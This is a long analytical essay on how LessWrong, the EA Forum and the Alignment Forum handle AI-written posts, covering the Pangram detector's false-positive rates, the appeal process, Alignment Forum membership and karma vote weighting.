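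In the EA Forum thread *How much of a post are you comfortable for AI to write?* (NickLaing, 2026), a commenter who had drafted a reply with Claude called AI "just an efficiency tool" and words a "delivery mechanism". NickLaing asked whether the commenter really believed that. The commenter, now writing unaided, partly withdrew the claim and admitted that Claude had influenced them. Without that question, readers would have thought the commenter's opinion was stronger than it was. Another participant described writing a careful reply to a post, only to learn that its author had not meant what it said.

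Critics of the essay mostly attacked the second step. One thought that anyone who talks to a model can see some thinking behind its words. TsviBT accepted that LLMs probably have the mental states needed for grammar and simple facts, but denied that they have the deeper processes that create new concepts. The essay also describes LLM text as not coming from a mind that investigates, runs experiments or corrects itself. A commenter replied that GPT-5 had written code and corrected its own work on a scientific task. That part of the premise was already doubtful in 2025 and is now out of date, because models routinely run experiments and revise their conclusions.

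For LessWrong's rule, it is enough that the named author did not write the text, so the moderators did not need to settle whether models have beliefs. Even if a model has beliefs, the author may not share them, and an author who is asked to justify a confident claim may find that they aren't confident in it. Heavy editing by a model can cause the same problem, since the model may add a qualifier or swap a word without the author noticing that the meaning has changed.

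This version is stronger because it holds even as models improve, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that people shouldn't present a model's words as their own. It doesn't justify excluding text openly attributed to a model, and it applies equally to human ghostwriters. One EA Forum member defended ghostwriting as a common practice, in which a busy senior researcher talks through a subject and a junior colleague writes it up. A LessWrong commenter saw nearly the same objection to ghostwriters and to LLMs, but thought ghostwriters had caused little trouble because they cost so much more.

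### Three hard cases

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of earlier writing, and edits the result. Read literally, the March 2026 definition might have required a content block around the entire post. Nanda listed four popular posts written with substantial LLM help, and said such a requirement would have meant either breaking the rule or publishing elsewhere. Habryka replied that the moderators had not considered transcription when they wrote the policy, and that light editing afterwards was fine. All four posts scored zero on the detector. The testimony argument supports Habryka's decision, because Nanda had the thoughts, said them aloud and could defend them.

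It is less clear how other authors can rely on that exemption, which the moderators gave in a comment and left out of the definition. Nanda suggested letting authors declare that they stand by a post as fully as if they had written it. A moderator replied that this was roughly the real standard, but that people, including some with high karma, were surprisingly bad at judging whether they met it. Authors may ask the moderators to check a post before publication, but a newcomer who dictates has no earlier posts to support such a request and is not supposed to use any AI text in a first submission.

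An author's original draft can help readers more than a declaration. In 2025, LessWrong featured a post that its author had produced with Claude Opus 4.1. A commenter worried about its first-person passages, including one about being online unsupervised as a teenager. The author then published the draft from before Claude's involvement, which contained those passages word for word. The draft showed that the memories were real, though readers could still disagree about whether the finished post counted as AI-generated.

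People who use AI to write in a second language can find it hard to check the result. NickLaing describes a French Canadian who gives an AI bullet points and then revises its English, partly because the AI often adds slightly different arguments. The writer believes the original points and can defend them, but has to catch the additions in a language they read less easily. Under the testimony argument, the practice is therefore acceptable only to the extent that the author can check what the model did.

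Both sites accept LLM help with grammar, but they differ on redrafting. Tremlett and Francis approve of letting an LLM redraft a non-native speaker's post, originally with a note from the author, while LessWrong would treat a substantial redraft as LLM output. One EA Forum commenter would rather read grammatical errors and odd word choices than neat summaries that change the meaning. Another warned that readers now tend to mistake unexplained AI prose for spam, and that this is unfair to people who only used a model to translate. Labels based on the finished text don't solve that problem, because software can't determine from the wording whether the ideas came from a careful draft in French or a one-line prompt. Authors can still explain their process at the top of the post, and could add the original text for readers who know the language.

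A machine-written proof is different because readers may not need to trust anyone. One commenter on the essay imagined a LessWrong post containing a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers, and another post collecting Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. Anyone with a computer could verify the number, so it would be just as valuable if an LLM had found it, but the veterans' accounts would be worthless if an LLM had made them up. A similar comment was about proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

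These examples show that the third step of the argument is too broad. Much of what people post is about the world, not themselves, and some of it can be checked directly. But for a proof about AI safety, a person or a reliable process still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in ordinary language. Somebody also has to defend the assumptions that link an idealised agent to a real system, which a proof checker cannot do.

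### Vouching that a sentence is worth reading

Even a correct proof may not be worth an hour of a reader's time. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator who partly dissented from the March 2026 policy, was more concerned about whether text is worth reading than about false statements in the first person. In a comment under *New LessWrong Editor!*, Raemon argued that posting a sentence implicitly vouches that it is interesting and worth adding to the conversation, whether or not it expresses the author's opinion. Someone who accepts two pages from a model, rather than choosing each sentence by hand, may not have asked whether every paragraph belongs there.

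Raemon thought more than three-quarters of LessWrong's users would be making a mistake by using LLMs for a significant part of their writing. The users Raemon would trust to do this had written, or obviously could write, several posts that scored over 100 karma. Voting had not been a reliable safeguard, since some posts that Raemon considered clear machine-written slop had reached about 20 karma. Raemon also wanted content blocks to look like quotations, so that people skimming would not mistake them for the main text.

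This objection also applies to material that the testimony argument does not cover, including checked proofs and openly labelled AI text, because whoever posts them is still asking for readers' time. But it depends on the quality of the writing, and Raemon expected that better models might change this position. Models have since improved, but Moffatt (2026), in *Is it OK to write blog posts with AI yet?*, still advises bloggers not to let LLMs write for them, while describing LLM writing as having gone from awful to "vaguely plausible".

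### Judging posts by their content

The main alternative is to judge a post by its content, whoever or whatever wrote it. *midtermist12's quick takes* treats any other standard as gatekeeping. Brad West, another EA Forum member, argued that a rule about drafting targets the wrong thing. An author can avoid a label by putting a model's false findings in their own words, while one who checks every claim and works through several drafts with a chatbot still gets labelled.

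Something close to the first case had already happened on LessWrong. The moderators featured a post about solar storms whose author had used LLMs in the research, and a reader later reported that an expert had found its plasma physics mostly wrong. A moderator who had defended the post then tentatively accepted that it contained more errors than it should have, but still thought critics were wrong to focus on the use of LLMs. The March 2026 rule would not require a label on such research if a person wrote the text. A list of what the author checked would do more to help readers judge whether the facts are right than a label about the prose.

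Restrictions also affect what people decide to write. Michael St Jules, a grantmaker who answered the EA Forum poll, pointed out that the alternative to an AI-written post may be no post, a worse one, or one that took its author away from more valuable work. On LessWrong, a user who was two-thirds of the way through a long series of dictated posts feared having to put all of it in content blocks. Another critic of the March policy expected it to burden conscientious people most, since they would give up a useful tool while less scrupulous authors kept using it. This is a strong argument against any rule that relies on authors to report their own AI use, and the EA Forum's experience with disclosure supports it.

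NickLaing accepted that some decent posts would never appear and thought the loss worthwhile. In this view, a forum is also a place where people get to know one another, and votes can sort good arguments from bad but cannot show who wrote them. Others disagreed about what the forum is for. OscarD mainly wanted good ideas and would gladly read an excellent AI-written post, but found current AI writing off-putting. Better AI writing would remove that objection but not all of NickLaing's, because people might still want somewhere to talk only to other people.

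Labels are useful because judging posts by their content, which would otherwise be the best policy, takes time. But a single label now covers very different kinds of work.

### Automated alignment research

The difference matters most when AI systems do the alignment research themselves. In early 2026, shortly before the new rule, the user Ebenezer Dukakis debated the issue with the moderator RobertM under *Raemon's Shortform*, Raemon's page of informal notes. Dukakis objected that authors would have to produce good automated research and then convince people to read it even though an AI had written it. The people who are best at the first task may lack the connections and reputation that help with the second. They would have little reason to spend weeks guiding a coding agent through a study if the site then grouped the result with careless chatbot essays.

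Dukakis suggested an exception for established users. Anyone with at least 100 karma could have a credit account for trustworthy LLM use, and would lose the credit by repeatedly posting rubbish. Alternatively, authors could give up some karma to have a post placed in a separate category. Either scheme would give authors something to lose, which is much of what testimony is supposed to provide, without requiring them to type every sentence. But neither would help a capable outsider with no karma.

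RobertM replied that LessWrong already welcomed research done with LLMs. Models had probably done a large part of the work behind a recent experimental post by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and RobertM expected that share to grow. Only AI-written text had to be marked. An expert could check a promising result and write it up, or use their own reputation to draw readers to it. RobertM thought that allowing unmarked AI text for the sake of a few good studies would do enormous harm, given what people were submitting.

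RobertM also said that models could not yet produce automated alignment research, or at least not so cheaply that an expert's time to check and present it would be the main expense. RobertM was more than 80% confident that useful work of this kind would come first from AI companies, and therefore thought that a hurdle for outsiders mattered little.

The first claim is now out of date. As of December 2026, AI systems do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies, can design experiments on AI, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Checking and explaining their results is therefore becoming a larger part of the work, so discouraging people who have done that well is more wasteful than before. The forecast about AI companies has held up better, but it is a weaker reason for the rule now that outsiders can use capable models too. RobertM had acknowledged that useful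 automated alignment research would force people to rethink a great deal.

Submissions still need sorting even though models have improved, because a confused study can look as polished as a careful one. A good label for automated research would show how it was checked. LessWrong's moderators have considered letting authors display the prompt and how much a person edited the output. Links to the code and data, and the name of anyone who had reproduced the result, would better help readers recognize a good study.

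### Labelled posts and the newcomers behind them

Labels have not ended the complaints at the EA Forum. The daily reader who found newcomers' posts buried under generated ones noted that the site had already flagged many of the generated posts as AI-written. But the page listing all posts did not show the flag, so the reader had to open the posts to see it. The reader wanted the forum to delete such posts, or at least to show the flag in the list.

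Another member asked what was wrong with the posts besides being AI-generated, having skimmed three and found a recognisable idea in each, including a proposal for directing resources to widows. That is a fair challenge to a blanket deletion rule, but finding those ideas required skimming the posts, and the original complaint was about having to do that every day. A third participant suggested that people with an interesting idea post it as a quick take without asking an AI to expand it. Readers could then see the idea in a minute and ask a model to elaborate if they wished.

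The head of the team that runs the forum replied that the labels should ideally tell people what they are about to read. The head said that padding a short thought with AI text was bad for the forum, but that people also used LLMs in good ways, so the team was unsure whether any clear rule against AI-written posts would work. The team would keep moving poor posts off the front page case by case.

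That reply does not solve the problem for people who read the full list of posts. These readers matter to newcomers because they may be the first to open a post with no votes. In the July policy, the EA Forum moderators said they might let users filter out AI-assisted posts. A filter, together with labels in the list, would help these readers find newcomers' unlabelled posts without the forum deleting anyone's work. Some good AI-assisted posts would lose readers, including posts by people who needed help with English, so the forum would still need volunteers or staff to look through the posts that others filter out.

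## Using an AI-text detector to screen posts

LessWrong and the EA Forum both use an AI-text detector called Pangram. When LessWrong's software rejects a newcomer's post, the author sometimes protests that they used no AI. How much moderators should trust that denial depends on how often Pangram is wrong and which kinds of text it gets wrong.

### How Pangram reaches a verdict

Pangram's developers start with texts they know people wrote. An LLM reads each one and writes a new text on the same topic, as Ronacher (2026) explains in *Interpreting Pangram*. Because the two texts share a topic, the detector has to learn how they differ in wording and structure. The developers also have LLMs edit human texts to varying degrees, according to Pangram's *Introducing AI Assistance Detection*, so that the detector learns from mixed writing too. Version 3.1, which Pangram (2026) released in January,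 splits a long document into windows and gives each one a label and a score between 0 and 1.

The results are easy to misread. "100% AI" looks like a statement of certainty, but the percentage is the share of the text that Pangram attributes to AI, as deBoer (2026) points out in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*. The score measures something else. eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, a company blog post that quotes the detector's documentation, gives the formula:

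score = P(AI-generated) + 0.5 × P(AI-assisted).

A score of 0.5 could mean that the detector rates the post as certainly AI-assisted (0 + 0.5 × 1), or that it gives even odds of the post being wholly human or wholly machine-written (0.5 + 0). A moderator would want to treat these posts differently, but a cut-off based on the score alone can't separate them. Pangram also reports high, medium or low confidence, but its documentation warns that this is not a calibrated probability, so "high" doesn't correspond to any known chance of being right.

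### How often it flags human writing

*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) claims that the current version of Pangram's detector flags 0.0041% of human texts as AI-written, about 1 in 24,000, and misses 0.34% of AI texts, about 1 in 300. These are the company's own figures, and the first comes from a million samples of English web pages, which are not much like alignment posts.

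The previous version's false alarm rate varied with the type of text. In the company's documentation, *Pangram 3.3*, Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) report that it wrongly flagged 0.02% of English academic texts, 0.17% of academic texts put through Google Translate (one text out of 600) and 0.49% of poems. They also warn that bullet lists, technical manuals and dense equations are more likely to trigger false alarms. Many alignment posts are full of lists and equations, and the company gives no error rate for mathematical writing.

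The error rate also depends on which label a site acts on. When Pangram introduced its labels for AI assistance in December 2025, it reported labeling 1 in 15,000 human essays as fully AI-generated, but 1 in 700 as lightly AI-assisted. A site that lowers its threshold, as LessWrong did in March 2026, should expect to flag more human writing by mistake.

Ruby tested the detector, Pangram, on LessWrong's archive in November 2026, partly to be fair to authors who denied using AI and partly in the hope of winning a bounty. The test cost $715, and the bounty went unclaimed. Ruby chose 1,226 passages from before 2020 that Pangram seemed likely to flag. They came from 658 authors and ran from 100 to 1,000 words, with a median of 320. Pangram flagged none of them as AI-written or AI-assisted, and none of another 631 passages from 2020 to 2022.

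Finding no wrongful flags in 1,226 human-written passages is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.24%, or two or three wrongful flags per 1,000 human-written submissions. If the true rate is p, the chance that all 1,226 passages pass is (1 − p)^1226. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.24%, so a higher rate would very probably have produced at least one wrongful flag. For a site with 500 human-written posts a month, a 0.24% rate would mean about one wrongful flag a month, while the company's own figure implies one every four years.

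The limit of 0.24% assumes that the passages are independent, but Ruby often took more than one from the same author. If Pangram tends to misjudge particular people because of how they write, the number of authors matters more than the number of passages. Calculated from the 658 authors instead, the limit rises to about 0.45%.

Another worry is that Pangram saw the old posts in training, labelled as human-written. VeryFinePrint, who runs a romance book community, tested for this by buying and scanning 45 old books that had no digital edition (*Scanning for Pangram errors*, 2026). Pangram divided the 2.9 million words into 8,029 segments and flagged four. All four contained text that the AI scanning software had invented, including a table in Chinese on a blank page. Memorisation can't explain that result, but the 45 books cover few writing styles and probably none that resembles an alignment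 post.

Other tests have found similarly few errors on human text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period, which the researchers assumed were written by humans. Pangram flagged two of them, and it cleared all 1,593 of the pages that an open detector had flagged. Epoch AI, a research group, found no false positives among 495 human-written passages.

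Smaller tests have looked for bias against particular groups of writers. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) describes a dispute over a *Pan African Review* article which argued that detectors penalise Africans for writing careful, formal English. The blogger Cremieux ran 150 of the magazine's articles from before 2024 through Pangram, which flagged none. The company behind Pangram also reports no errors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers.

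| Test | Human-written texts | Wrongful flags | Highest error rate consistent with the result (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 web pages | 2 | 0.03% |
| VeryFinePrint | 8,029 book segments | 0 | 0.04% |
| Ruby | 1,226 LessWrong passages | 0 | 0.24% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | 0 | 0.6% |
| Cremieux, reported by Whitcomb | 150 magazine articles | 0 | 2% |
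| Non-native essays, reported by Masrour and colleagues | 91 essays | 0 | 3% |

The last two rows are good evidence against a large bias, but they are also consistent with an error rate of 1% or 2% for these groups, which would be hundreds of times the advertised rate. Most of this evidence also comes from text written before chatbots were common. People who now read AI-written text every day may be picking up its habits, and the older text can't show whether Pangram would flag their writing.

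### What a flag means for newcomers and regulars

An error rate of 1 in 10,000 means that Pangram flags 1 in 10,000 human texts. VeryFinePrint makes the common mistake of reading it as the chance that a flagged text is human. That chance also depends on how much of the screened writing is human.

In Ruby's samples for 2026, Pangram flagged 74% of new users' posts, so at most about 26 in every 100 were human-written. Even at an error rate of 0.24%, those 26 would produce about 0.06 wrongful flags, so fewer than 1 flag in 1,000 would be wrong. Pangram flagged only 6% of established users' posts, so as many as 94 in 100 may have been human-written. The same error rate would then make up to 1 flag in 26 wrong, compared with about 1 in 1,600 at the company's claimed rate.

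LessWrong therefore needs to be more cautious when screening posts by regular authors than posts by newcomers. This is awkward for a site that wants to treat newcomers fairly, because a newcomer who wrote every word is in a weak position when so many other newcomers submit AI-written text.

The samples are small, so the true share for new users, estimated from 80 posts, could be anywhere from about 63% to 82%. Even the low end is far above the 16% of 2024, and false positives are much too rare to explain the rise. The increase among established users, from 3% to 6%, is a change from about two posts to five and could easily be chance.

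### Mixed text

All these calculations treat each text as either human-written or machine-written, but many disputes are likely to involve writing that is partly both. Tests on purely human text can't show how Pangram classifies a post that a person wrote and a chatbot then tidied.

In July 2026, a reader accused the essayist Freddie deBoer of using AI in a year-old essay, pointing to a section of about 300 words that Pangram rated 100% AI-written with high confidence. DeBoer, who says he wrote it without AI, then submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words, and Pangram rated it 100% human, also with high confidence. When he split the flagged section into smaller pieces, Pangram didn't flag those either.

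Readers have only deBoer's word for who wrote the section, but the verdicts contradict one another, so the detector made a mistake whoever wrote it. deBoer also reports that AI text could pass as human when placed inside human text, and that human text could be flagged when placed inside AI text. This is probably because Pangram judges each passage partly by the text around it. The company acknowledges a milder version of this problem in its documentation for Pangram 3.3, where it explains that the previous version sometimes labelled the later parts of long AI documents as human.

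deBoer's accuser had also picked out the most suspicious section. A 5,000-word essay contains about 17 passages of that length, and anyone who checks them one at a time has 17 chances of finding a false alarm. This makes the case weaker evidence against LessWrong's practice of scoring a post than against readers who paste in a paragraph to catch somebody out.

Ten days after deBoer's essay, Glickenhaus and colleagues said that Pangram 4 is better at finding where human writing stops and AI writing begins. LessWrong could easily check this. Ruby's 1,226 passages are known human text, so the moderators could ask an LLM to correct the grammar in each, which the site's rule allows, and run them through Pangram again. The share flagged would estimate how often Pangram flags human writing because of permitted AI help. The moderators could do the same with translation, which Pangram (2026) still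 listed as future work in May.

Missed AI text is a smaller problem for a forum, since a moderator still reads a newcomer's post that gets past the software, but it is more common than Pangram's headline figure suggests. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 caught only 71% of the machine-written texts in languages other than English. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that AI versions of academic texts scored high, but mostly no longer did after being rewritten again to sound human. Pangram claims to catch 98.8% of text from 13 common tools that do this kind of rewriting, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. These last two results may differ because of the version tested or the method of rewriting. Either way, people who try to hide their use of AI are the most likely to escape detection.

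### Words, ideas and quality

Even when a detector is right, moderators learn only who wrote the words, not whose ideas they express. In September 2026, the programmer Armin Ronacher showed how much the two can differ. He had an LLM turn a post by the investor David Sacks into an outline, and had Claude Opus 5 write a new post from it. Pangram classified the result as 100% AI. Ronacher then rewrote it by hand, paragraph by paragraph, until no sentence was the same, using an LLM only to fix typos at the end. The final wording is his, but the argument and its order came from Claude's draft, and originally from Sacks.

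Neel Nanda's dictated posts, by contrast, expressed Nanda's own thoughts. They scored zero, so the detector missed even the words that Gemini contributed.

Pangram's score does not measure a post's quality. A person can write up bad physics, as in the LessWrong post on solar storms, and a machine-written proof may be correct. The score works as a crude filter for newcomers' submissions because machine wording, borrowed ideas and poor quality often occur together in them. That connection will weaken as capable researchers increasingly let models write up their results. Moderators who treat the score as a measure of quality will then reject more good work, even if Pangram correctly identifies the text as machine-written.

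### What an appeal should require

An appeal should address the reason for the rejection. If LessWrong rejects a post because it seems AI-written, the author has to show that a person wrote it. Arguing that the ideas are original doesn't show this, even if they are. A newcomer in that position should rewrite the post without AI help.

A new user's denial should not be enough on its own to overturn a flag. Suppose that every wrongly flagged author appeals, and that 5% of rightly flagged authors also deny using AI. Even with an error rate of 0.24%, fewer than 2 in 100 denials from new users would be true. Among established users, up to 44 in 100 could be true, so their denials deserve careful review from the start.

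Many of the others will be honestly mistaken, because they think of a chatbot's rewrite as editing. The moderators should therefore first ask which tools the author used and for what. The author could then supply the document's edit history, a recording of the dictation or a draft in their first language. A model can produce a convincing rough draft on request, so a history kept by an online editor is better evidence than a pasted file. An author who has none of these could send something they published before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. If Pangram flags that too, it is probably reacting to the author's style.

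Moderators should also run the complete post again without its headings, lists and equations. Neither they nor the author should rely on an excerpt, since deBoer got opposite answers by cutting the text differently. Moderators should tell the author which passages the software flagged. That would help a few people disguise machine text, but anyone can already buy access to Pangram, and the EA Forum shows authors its label while they draft. If the drafts are inconclusive, it would help to ask the author a question or two about the argument. A good answer would show that someone can defend the post, though it wouldn't prove who wrote it.

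Reviewing appeals need not take much time. At the July 2025 rate of eight rejections a day, if one author in 20 appealed, the moderators would have about 12 cases a month, which would take two hours at ten minutes each. If they published how many rejections they reversed and what kind of AI help the authors had used, the site would have its first figures on the mixed writing that Ruby's test left out.

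## Karma and membership at the Alignment Forum

Software can estimate who wrote a post, but people still have to judge its quality. A small group of members does this on the Alignment Forum, while on LessWrong all users do it through karma, the score that posts and users earn from other users' votes.

### Who can post there

Anyone may post on LessWrong once the moderators have approved their first submission. The Alignment Forum shows only a selection of LessWrong's content. Its members can post on it directly and can promote anyone's LessWrong post or comment to it. Since August 2021, non-members have also been able to submit work. According to *Welcome & FAQ!*, the administrators decide within three days and explain any rejection in at least one sentence. The post goes up on LessWrong in the meantime and stays there whatever they decide. In August 2026 the site still showed non-members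 a notice with the same terms, *This is how submissions work for non-members of the AI Alignment Forum*. These terms predate LessWrong's tighter screening, so a first-time author presumably has to satisfy LessWrong's moderators as well.

The usual way to become a member is to publish good alignment work on LessWrong until members regularly promote it. Doing alignment research for a living is not enough, and the administrators are likely to offer membership only after several members are excited to see someone's work. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, described a partly automatic process in which the site would recommend frequently promoted authors to the moderators. The process has also been informal at times. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, someone who had approved a few applications listed two other routes, which were being known to the administrators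 for good alignment work and attending certain events. The FAQ puts the membership at 50 to 100 people, but the 2018 version gave the same figure, so it is not a reliable estimate of the current number.

The Alignment Forum also has its own karma. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* explained that a separate score would better reflect what technical researchers think of a post. The Alignment Forum displays only this score, while LessWrong displays it beside the ordinary one. Non-members can earn Alignment Forum karma and vote with it after someone promotes one of their posts or comments. Many new accounts can therefore change a post's score on LessWrong without affecting its score on the Alignment Forum. But the arrangement makes rank very visible, and one early commenter hated that LessWrong now had "even more explicit status stratification".

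### The complaint of 2021

In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021), a doctoral student in interpretability described trying to join. The student applied twice in 2020, the second time with more detail about their research, and heard nothing. In December, Owen Shen, a friend who was already a member, contacted a moderator, who suggested posting on LessWrong and waiting for promotion. A third application also went unanswered. The student learned that posting on LessWrong was the main route to membership only in April 2021, a week before publishing a long review of interpretability research with Shen.

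Shen had to post the review, correct its typos and handle the comments, because the student could not reply on the Alignment Forum to comments on their own work. When Shen asked again, the moderator declined to make the student a member and mentioned that nobody was responsible for promoting people to membership.

The student accepted that the forum needed a high bar, but wanted the operators to publish it and answer applicants. The student also worried about how the forum would look to academics if they heard it was for AI safety and then found they could join in only through a website about rationality.

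One of the operators apologised and said that the form was never really an application. The team used it to help choose whom to invite, and did not reply to submissions. Co-authors could not answer comments because of a bug. The operator also gave two reasons for keeping membership closed. When the team was setting up the forum, researchers had agreed almost unanimously that they would not take part in an open one, because open forums are usually so poor. And since any member can promote other people's work, a member is more like a curator than an author, so the team has to trust members' judgement.

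The student's case showed that the process was failing. The student applied three times and got no answer, and even a member with a personal contact could not find out how the process worked. Another regular user wrote in the same discussion that they had not known that members often promoted comments from LessWrong. We can't tell from one case how many good researchers the forum was missing, but the operator's later replies suggest that the team had considered this student's record and decided that it fell short, rather than overlooking the applications. The operator added that the team might have a blind spot about "transparency work", which here means interpretability, and might later feel silly about the decision. A small group can only recognise good work in areas it follows, and interpretability has since become a major part of the field.

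The operators' claim about what researchers wanted is plausible, but it rests on their own account of private conversations. During the beta test, they asked 34 people they had invited whether the connection with LessWrong would make them contribute more or less. On a scale from 0 to 6, where 3 meant no effect, the average was 3.7 and only one person answered below 3, so almost none of them expected the connection to an open site to discourage them. The operators did not ask whether these people would have joined a fully open forum, and they had no comparable answers from researchers they had not invited.

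The argument about curators justifies limiting who can promote other people's work, but not requiring the same level of trust to answer a comment, since a site can grant the two permissions separately. It also describes members' permissions more accurately than most members' behavior. One member, who had promoted a few comments but never anyone else's post, was surprised to hear the role described as curation. The operator agreed that a few people did nearly all of the curation.

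They also disagreed about whether the forum was more closed than academia. The operator pointed out that outsiders can almost never comment publicly on a journal article, while anyone can comment on LessWrong and get an answer. The student replied that anyone can submit a paper to a conference, and that getting a safety paper accepted at one had been easier than getting this post onto the Alignment Forum. LessWrong does make it easy to reply to researchers, but in early 2021 an outsider had no clear way to ask for a decision on whether a post could appear on the Alignment Forum.

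The operator first objected that giving feedback on every submission would take two or three full-time staff. The student suggested a single sentence, which is what submitters are promised in the review queue that opened that August. The queue has become more important since then because new content on LessWrong more than tripled in 2025, according to Lightcone Infrastructure, and much of it broke the rules on AI text. If a few members still do most of the promoting, they are less likely to come across a good post by a stranger, so its author has more reason to submit it directly. The operators have not published how many submissions they accept.

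### How LessWrong counts votes

LessWrong gives more weight to the votes of users with more karma. Anyone can cast a normal vote with a click or a strong vote by holding the button down. The table lists some of the November 2025 weights from *Vote Strength*, LessWrong's guide to the system.

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
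| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Suppose 20 newcomers with less than 10 karma each upvote a comment, and three established users with 10,000 karma each strong-downvote it. The newcomers add 20 points and the established users subtract 27, so the comment ends at −7, leaving aside the author's own vote. Strong votes would not help the newcomers, because theirs also count for one point. The score would have been +14 if the established users had cast normal downvotes, and +17 if every vote counted equally.

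A commenter on the guide recalls that the vote weights were partly meant to stop sudden bursts of new users from swamping the site and its culture. The weights do this, but they make the scores more accurate only if established users are sufficiently better judges than new ones.

A standard result in voting theory can be used to check these weights. If voters judge independently, and each is right with probability p, the group is right most often when each vote has a weight proportional to ln(p / (1 − p)). An expert who is right 80% of the time should then have about seven times the weight of a newcomer who is right 55% of the time, but only 3.4 times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time. The ratio of nine in the example would suit experts who are right about 86% of the time and newcomers who are right about 55% of the time. Those rates may be realistic for a technical question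 about training models, but they are less likely to be realistic for a dispute about how the community should behave.

The calculation also assumes that karma measures judgement. People earn karma mostly by writing, and it accumulates, so a user can reach 10,000 through years of pleasant comments on other subjects. The Alignment Forum's separate score reduces this problem because it counts only votes on alignment work. In *Revisiting the karma system*, an EA Forum user who had written fewer than a dozen top-level posts had a vote worth 5 points and thought that was far too much. The user was mainly concerned about top-level posts, but added that one or two strong votes can stand out on a comment because comments attract much less interest. Such votes give a small group a lot of influence over what others read, and may narrow the range of opinion.

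Many users with powerful votes use them sparingly. A LessWrong user with a 10-point vote said they rarely used it on comments, because most comments score between 0 and 10 and the effect felt enormous. Another, commenting on *Vote Strength*, had strong-voted on no more than 1% or 2% of comments in the previous six weeks, but often casts strong votes during community controversies, when a few people with similar views can do the most to bury opposing views. Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, goes further than LessWrong by giving users moderation powers as they earn points.

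LessWrong also lets readers score comments separately for quality and agreement. The agreement score does not affect the author's karma or the order of the comments. Alignment research needs critics, and separate scores let a reader upvote a critic's careful argument while recording disagreement with it. Posts have only one score, so readers who dislike a conclusion may vote the post down. An EA Forum post drawn from a long critique of effective altruism stood at −5 after 17 votes, and a commenter blamed this largely on the lack of a disagreement button. Even with both buttons, some readers will think badly of an argument because they reject its conclusion.

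### Early votes and late comments

Votes are most useful as evidence of quality when people cast them independently, but the running total is visible to everyone. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested how earlier votes affect later ones, using about 101,000 new comments on a news discussion site. They randomly gave some comments a fake upvote and others a fake downvote, and left the rest alone. A fake upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by 25% on average. Because the upvotes were assigned at random, differences in comment quality can't explain this. Readers tended to correct the fake downvotes. How much readers followed earlier votes also varied with the subject of the discussion.

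On LessWrong, the size of a post's first vote depends on its author's karma. By default, authors strong-upvote their own posts, so a newcomer's post starts at 1 point and one by an author with 10,000 karma starts at 9. Higher-scoring posts also stay on the front page longer, where they can collect more votes. An established author's post may well deserve some of this advantage, but the experiment suggests that part of the eventual gap in scores would appear even if the posts were equally good.

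The 25% figure is not a reliable estimate for alignment research, where the effect on expert readers could be smaller or larger than in the experiment. People can react to a news comment in seconds, while an expert who has followed a proof can reject it for their own reasons, whatever its score. But a long conceptual argument can take an hour to check, and a busy expert may use the score to decide whether to start. Some LessWrong users also counteract herding by voting to move a post towards the score they think it deserves. One described strong-downvoting a post that they would have upvoted if its karma had been lower.

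Slashdot, a technology news site, instead gave randomly chosen regular users a few points to spend within a few days on raising or lowering comments' scores, which ranged from −1 to 5. Other users then judged whether those decisions were fair. In *Slash(dot) and Burn*, Lampe and Resnick (2004) found that users generally considered the moderation fair and that the scores distinguished between comments. But much of a conversation could pass before moderators identified the best and worst comments, and only about half of the decisions judged unfair were later offset by an opposite one. Moderators were also more likely to overlook comments that arrived late, replied to other comments or already had low scores.

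Slow scoring does less harm on a research forum than it did on Slashdot, because people read good posts for years, while Slashdot discussions ended quickly. The problem with late comments probably applies here too, especially to newcomers, whose first comments have to wait for a moderator. An unfair vote can also be harder to correct. One opposing decision was enough on Slashdot, but on LessWrong it takes votes from nine newcomers to cancel one strong downvote from a user with 10,000 karma.

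Karma also favours subjects that many people can judge. According to an analysis on the EA Forum, posts about the community get votes from nearly everyone, so they stay visible longer than specialised posts that few readers can follow. A mathematical alignment post with 15 points may have impressed everyone who understood it. The Alignment Forum's score partly corrects for this because it excludes most general readers' votes.

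### Voting again a year later

Each year, LessWrong users reassess posts that are roughly one to two years old. By then, the excitement that produced the early votes has faded, and people may know whether an idea proved useful. According to *LessWrong Review*, users first spend two weeks nominating posts, and a post advances if it gets two preliminary votes. They then debate the nominated posts for four weeks. Posts with at least one written review go on to a final two-week vote.

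The final vote is quadratic, so each increase in support for a post takes more points than the last. In the textbook version, a vote of strength n uses n² points, so a voter with 100 points can give one post a vote of strength 10, or 100 posts a vote of strength 1 each. This discourages people from using all their points on a favourite, while still letting them show that they value one post much more than another.

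The review of posts from 2024 began with 4,826 posts. Users nominated 671 of them (about 14%), and 196 (4%) received at least one review, according to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*. The review is therefore much better at demoting overrated posts than at finding neglected ones. Users have to remember a post to nominate it, and few remember one that dropped out of view in its first two days because nobody influential upvoted it.

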